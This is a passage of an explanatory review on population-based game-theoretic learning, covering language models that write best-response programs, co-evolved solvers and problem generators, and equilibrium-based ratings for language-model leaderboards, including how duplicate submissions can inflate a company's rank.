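Defenders of populations can reply that these tests measure only part of what a population is for. Exploitability doesn't measure how much a policy wins by against a weak opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium earns 0 against someone who always plays rock, while a player with paper in its population could earn 1 after recognizing the opponent. In Leduc poker, PSRO won more than neural fictitious self-play against fixed opponents, even though it was easier to exploit. The five-game benchmark doesn't test this, because its matches are between trained policies and a near-equilibrium one. The Generals.io agent won 82.5 per cent of its rated games overall and 70 per cent against players rated 100 or higher, so a fixed policy does win more often against weaker players, but those figures don't show how much more an adaptive player would win.

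Another gap is coordination with unfamiliar partners. Sokota and colleagues also trained Ataraxos on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give one another limited hints. With two players it averaged 24.65 points out of 25 and got a perfect score in 78 per cent of games. But its partners came from the same training run, and a hint is useful only if the partner interprets it as intended. The Hanabi scores therefore can't be used to detect the overfitting to partners that Lanctot and colleagues found in laser tag, and zero-sum games such as Stratego don't test for it. A population would give the learner several partners, though the population could still settle on conventions that outsiders don't share.

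A single policy can also have a weakness that ordinary opponents don't find, as KataGo did. Ataraxos held up against a champion who looked for such a weakness over 20 games, but the researchers who beat KataGo trained a program to look for one. AlphaStar's main exploiters searched for weaknesses throughout training.

A population also maps out a game's strategies. Researchers could freeze copies of a single policy during self-play and build a payoff table from them afterwards, but AlphaStar's data suggest that such a table would miss a lot. A table of only main agents would have made StarCraft look almost transitive. Vinyals and colleagues counted cycles of three players in which each beat the next at least 70 per cent of the time. About 3 million involved an exploiter, and only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents' copies. The league had more exploiters than main agents, but that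 explains only part of the difference. If a quarter of the players had been copies of main agents, matching main agents' share of the agents, and cycles had been spread evenly, about 47,000 would have involved main agents alone.

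## What changes when the policies are programs or language models?

Reinforcement learning is only one way to find a best response. A language model can also read the opponents' programs and write a new one to beat them, in which case the population consists of source code instead of neural networks. Language models can also be the strategies in the payoff table, as on leaderboards that compare their answers to the same prompts.

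### Writing the best response as code

Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, replaced the oracle in PSRO with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, and kept the rest of the loop. Producing each new program takes three steps:

1. Write a prompt that contains the rules of the game, the required format, and the opponents that the equilibrium uses, either as source code or as a summary in plain English.
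2. Ask the model for a program that beats the equilibrium mixture.
3. Play the new program against the mixture and, in some versions, send the result back for revision.

The zero-shot version keeps the first program the model writes. Linear refinement has the model revise the program up to ten times while it is still losing to the mixture. The most elaborate version evolves many programs at once with AlphaEvolve, which Li, Schultz and colleagues used to design solvers.

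The main test was rock-paper-scissors with 1,000 throws per match. Random play breaks even on average against any opponent, so a program has to spot patterns to beat weak ones. After 20 rounds, the researchers played each method's final mixture against 43 hand-written programs from international competitions. Population return is the average number of points won per match, and population exploitability is the average loss to whichever of the 43 does best against the mixture. The aggregate score is the return minus the exploitability.

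| Method | Population return | Population exploitability | Aggregate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | 50.5 | 25.2 | 25.4 |
| Linear refinement, reads code of five opponents | 159.8 | 37.7 | 122.1 |
| Zero-shot, reads summaries | 130.2 | 66.7 | 63.5 |
| Zero-shot, no information about opponents | 135.3 | 614.2 | −478.9 |
| PSRO with a neural network | −108.9 | 423.2 | −532.1 |
| Contextual regret minimizer, trained by self-play | 164.8 | 16.3 | 148.5 |
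| Language model with 70 billion parameters, choosing every throw | 201.0 | 45.8 | 155.2 |

AlphaEvolve had the lowest exploitability of the code-writing versions, at 25.2 ± 20.3. Some of that figure may be noise. A random player can't be exploited, but its score over 1,000 throws has a standard deviation of about 26 points, so if it played each of the 43 opponents 16 times, its worst average would typically be about −14. But the figure also understates how exploitable AlphaEvolve's programs are, because none of the 43 opponents was designed to beat them.

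AlphaEvolve's return is low because the oracle gains little by learning to exploit weak opponents, which lose their weight in the equilibrium as the loop improves the population. The version that received no information about its opponents still had a high return, which suggests that much of the skill at beating weak programs came from what Gemini already knew about the game. Reading the opponents mainly reduced the worst loss.

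The contextual regret minimizer had a higher aggregate score than the average score of any code-writing version. PSRO with a neural network did worse than random play on all three scores, so it is a weak baseline. The strongest competitor was an older language model that predicts the opponent's next move on every throw. It needs 1,000 model calls per match, while linear refinement needs at most 20 × 11 = 220 calls to write all its programs, and none to play them.

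### When the newest program gets all the weight

Hennes and colleagues also varied which opponents the model saw. One filter kept only programs above a minimum weight in the equilibrium, and another always kept the five programs with the most weight. The table gives the aggregate scores:

| Version | Form of the opponents | Top five | Minimum weight | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Code | 30.9 | 7.4 | −54.3 |
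| Zero-shot | Summaries | 55.8 | 46.9 | 63.5 |
| Linear refinement | Code | 122.1 | −125.8 | 84.5 |
| Linear refinement | Summaries | −44.3 | −26.4 | 67.7 |

The equilibrium often appears to concentrate on the most recent program, so the minimum-weight filter leaves the model with a single opponent. The model then writes a program that beats that opponent but loses to others.

If a new program beats every earlier one, the equilibrium must play it all the time, since any other mixture would lose to it. An oracle that finds such a program therefore gets fewer programs in its next prompt.

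The evidence for the explanation is mixed. Showing the model five opponents helped a lot in the third row, but the differences in the other rows are smaller than the variation between runs. The filter also changes only the prompt. The score that guides revision is still the payoff against the equilibrium, so a program that beats only the newest opponent can still score well. A solver such as projected replicator dynamics, which keeps a minimum share for every old policy, would change both the prompt and the score.

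### Poker and readable programs

In a version of Leduc poker with 100 hands per match, the AlphaEvolve programs lost 4.4 chips per match to a near-perfect equilibrium player. They won 110.3 from an opponent who always calls, while the equilibrium player won only 62.1. Hennes and colleagues treat the small loss to the equilibrium player as a sign of robustness, but an equilibrium player doesn't try to exploit anyone. In rock-paper-scissors, it would only tie on average with a player who always plays rock. The only other test opponent always folds when it can, so none of the test opponents looks for weaknesses.

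The main attraction of the method is that researchers can learn how a policy works by reading its code, which nobody can do with a neural network. The rock-paper-scissors program with the highest return runs 32 predictors of the opponent's next move and weights each one's vote by the fifth power of its recent score. A predictor that is always right builds up three times the score of one that guesses at random, so its vote counts 3⁵ = 243 times as much. The program can therefore rely almost entirely on whichever predictor is working.

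Anyone analyzing these programs still has to read the code, not just its comments. The best poker program estimates the expected value of each legal action and takes the highest, but its opening comment describes a strategy based on a single "bravery" parameter that does not appear in the program's initial settings.

### Growing a pool without an equilibrium

Other researchers grow populations of programs without solving a payoff table. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write programs for Core War, a 1984 game in which programs share a computer's memory and try to crash one another. Each new program fights in an arena with all earlier ones, so old programs keep influencing training, as they do in fictitious play.

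Programs trained for one round against a single opponent together beat or tied 283 of 294 human-written programs, but each one alone beat only about 28 per cent. With more rounds, individual programs beat a wider range of human ones, and separate runs produced programs that behaved more alike. Because these policies are text, a simple model could also estimate their strength without any games being played. Using only a numerical summary of the source code, it explained 46 per cent of the variation in new programs' general strength. These estimates are too rough to fill in a payoff table, but they could help to decide which programs to test in a full set of games.

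*PolicyEvolve* (2025) likewise keeps a global pool of programs but uses Elo ratings to help choose opponents. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) evolves programs of 500 to 1,700 lines for a capture-the-flag contest between teams of three simulated boats. Its system, FAMOU, adds each new champion to the pool of test opponents and doubles the weight of the opponent that is hardest for that champion, lowering the other weights to compensate. This rule has the same purpose as AlphaStar's preference for hard opponents.

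When DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the programs, FAMOU's won 61.7 per cent of their games against opponents they had never met. Programs from two systems with fixed test opponents won 34.2 and 31.2 per cent. The better of those two had won 78 per cent against the opponents it trained on, so it had clearly overfitted. All three systems ran for 400 iterations, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of FAMOU's growing pool, because FAMOU also used more computation per iteration and replaced quick scores with longer tests before choosing a champion. Single runs with one feature removed suggest that every feature helped, but repeated runs of the same system varied a lot.

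The longer tests reduce sampling noise, which affects any payoff table. Li, Ge and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.11 between scores from three games per opponent and scores from 20 to 40 games. For two evenly matched programs, the standard deviation of a win rate is 29 percentage points after three games and 11 after 20. A search that tries hundreds of programs and keeps the one with the highest three-game score will therefore often keep a program that was lucky.

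### Solvers against problem makers

The opponents in a meta-game don't have to be players. *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery*, from January 2026, sets programs that solve optimization problems against programs that generate hard ones. The payoff is the gap between the solver's result and a reference answer, as a fraction of the reference. The solver minimizes this gap and the generator maximizes it, so the game is zero-sum.

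Packing items into bins that hold 10 units is a simple case. Items arrive one at a time, and the solver can't move them later. Suppose three items of size 3 arrive, followed by three of size 7. A solver that packs tightly puts the three small items together and needs four bins, but three would be enough, so the gap is 1/3. A solver that gives each small item its own bin gets this sequence right. If only the three small items arrive, however, it uses three bins instead of one, for a gap of 2:

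| Solver | Small items, then large | Small items only |
|---|---|---|
| Packs tightly | 1/3 | 0 |
| Leaves room | 0 | 2 |

At equilibrium, the solver packs tightly 6/7 of the time and the generator sends the large items 6/7 of the time, which gives an average gap of 2/7. The next solver program trains against that mixture of sequences, and the next generator trains against that mixture of solvers.

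The researchers ran eight rounds with the language model DeepSeek-V3.2. They compared the result with the same evolutionary program search, called EoH, trained on a fixed kind of problem. A solver program here is a small part of a larger procedure, such as a rule that scores each bin or each possible next customer. The table gives average gaps in per cent for some of the test sets:

| Problem | Test set | Fixed training problems | Co-evolution |
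|---|---|---|---|
| Bin packing | Same type as the fixed training problems | 1.56 | 1.20 |
| Bin packing | Hard set, random order | 8.40 | 8.06 |
| Bin packing | Hard set, smallest items first | 40.02 | 12.45 |
| Shortest tour of cities | Random maps | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Shortest tour of cities | Benchmark maps, 501 to 1,000 cities | 3.40 | 1.43 |
| Shortest tour of cities | Benchmark maps, over 1,000 cities | 4.20 | 3.00 |
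| Delivery routes | Benchmark family A | 20.19 | 16.85 |
| Delivery routes | Benchmark family F | 59.78 | 28.71 |

Co-evolution helped most on the test problems that differed most from the fixed training set. When small items arrived first, EoH did exactly as badly as two textbook rules, which suggests that it had learned nothing about leaving room for later items. The delivery programs' routes are still much worse than the reference routes because the programs build each route greedily, one customer at a time.

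The paper also reports tours slightly shorter than the best known ones on several benchmark maps. Those best known tours are provably optimal, so the difference almost certainly comes from rounding the distances.

This study tests the value of the population more directly than most comparisons in games, because its baselines use the same search procedure. One baseline trained on a richer fixed mixture of maps. Another let solver and generator evolve against each other but kept only the newest program on each side. Both improved on ordinary EoH but did worse than the full method, especially on larger maps. The full method also did better than EoH when both ran for the same time. Even with the much smaller LLaMA-3-8B, it beat EoH running on DeepSeek in most settings.

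### Rating language models

Language-model leaderboards have the same problem with copies as payoff tables do. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, users see two anonymous answers to a prompt and vote for the better one. The site fits one rating per model to all the votes, so a skill counts for more when many prompts test it.

*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* replaces the average with an equilibrium of a three-player game. One player chooses a prompt, and the other two, called the king and the rebel, each choose a model. The king scores between −1 and 1 depending on whose answer is better, and the rebel gets the negative of that score. The rebel also loses 1 for choosing the same model as the king. The prompt player gets the absolute value of the king's score, and so prefers prompts that separate the models. A model's rating is what the king would gain by switching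 to it, so models that the king uses at equilibrium rate about 0 and the rest rate lower.

The judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which isn't a player, filled in the table by comparing 17 models' answers to 500 prompts. It judged each pair of models eight times on each prompt, for 544,000 comparisons in all.

This game isn't zero-sum and has many equilibria, so the researchers needed a rule for choosing among them that copies of a strategy can't distort. Their "affinity entropy" adds up the weight on identical strategies before measuring how evenly a mixture spreads its weight. In the version they used, it equals the Gini impurity of the weights on groups of copies. If a player has strategy A and three copies of strategy B, ordinary Gini impurity is highest when each of the four gets a quarter, which gives B three-quarters of the weight. Affinity entropy is highest when A gets half and the copies of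 B share the other half.

The researchers then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. Its Elo rank fell sharply with 250 copies, but its equilibrium rank stayed first even with 500. When they changed the copies' payoffs by up to 0.01, the guarantee no longer applied, but the equilibrium rankings shifted only gradually, even with 1,000 near-copies. The equilibrium doesn't correct errors in the table, though. Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked first in a table it had filled in itself, and the researchers warn that it may favor its own answers.

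They also simulated what happens when developers try to raise their models' ratings. Each simulated model had a level for each of several skills, and each prompt tested some mixture of them. If prompts put 60 per cent of their weight on coding and 40 per cent on writing, a unit of improvement raises a model's average by 0.6 in coding but only 0.4 in writing. Developers who maximized Elo therefore kept improving the most common skill. Adding new prompts that best separated the models made the specialization worse, because the models already differed most on that skill. Under equilibrium ratings, developers shifted their focus between skills as the models caught up on each one.

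### The price of ignoring copies

*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) finds the coarse correlated equilibrium that players would lose the most by leaving, and rates each model by how much a player would lose by always using it instead of following the equilibrium. The ratings are unique, so users don't have to choose among equilibria, and they don't change when someone adds copies or mixtures of existing strategies. Linear programs can calculate them.

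Suppose model A scores 1 on coding tasks and 0 on writing tasks, and model B scores the reverse. With three coding tasks and one writing task, A averages 0.75 and B averages 0.25. In the deviation-rating equilibrium, coding and writing each come up half the time, and both players use A for coding and B for writing. A player who always used A would lose by 1 on writing tasks, which come up half the time, so A's rating is −1/2. B's rating is also −1/2, and adding more coding tasks doesn't change either rating.

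The result would be the same with a hundred coding tasks and one writing task, so a model that is best at one narrow task can tie with one that is best at everything else. That makes sense if nobody knows which tasks matter, but a user who mostly writes code would learn more from a weighted average.

Marris, Liu and colleagues applied the method to 18 groups of tasks from LiveBench, using data from August 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place, and each did especially well on a different task. All four models are long out of date, but the method would treat current specialists the same way.

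### Submitting the same model twice

Copies of models cause a different problem, because votes are noisy. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company that submits one model twice gets two noisy scores for it and can advertise the better one. If ten companies each enter one equally good model, each has a 10 per cent chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies instead, its chance rises to 5/14, or about 36 per cent.

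They simulated this on rankings from January 1, 2026, treating Arena's published scores as correct. Some models gained seven or more places from a single extra copy. Scores near the top are close together. When the researchers wrote, the first-ranked model beat the twentieth only 58 per cent of the time. By Hoeffding's inequality, it would take about 290 direct votes to be 95 per cent sure that such a lead is real. Arena typically has tens to hundreds of votes per pair, though its ratings also use each model's results against all the others.

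Their remedy, You-Rank-We-Rank, requires each company to rank its own models. A model's score then can't exceed the score of any model that its maker ranked above it. Suppose two copies of a model score 1,500 and 1,520. If the company ranked the first copy higher, both get 1,500; otherwise, they keep their scores. Since the company can't know in advance which copy will score higher, its best score is 1,500 half the time and 1,520 the other half, just as if it had entered only one copy.

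An equilibrium rating wouldn't remove this advantage by itself. Its guarantee applies to copies with identical payoffs, and two copies of a model rarely get identical votes. The copy that gets luckier votes looks like a slightly stronger model, so the equilibrium may give it weight that a single copy wouldn't have received.
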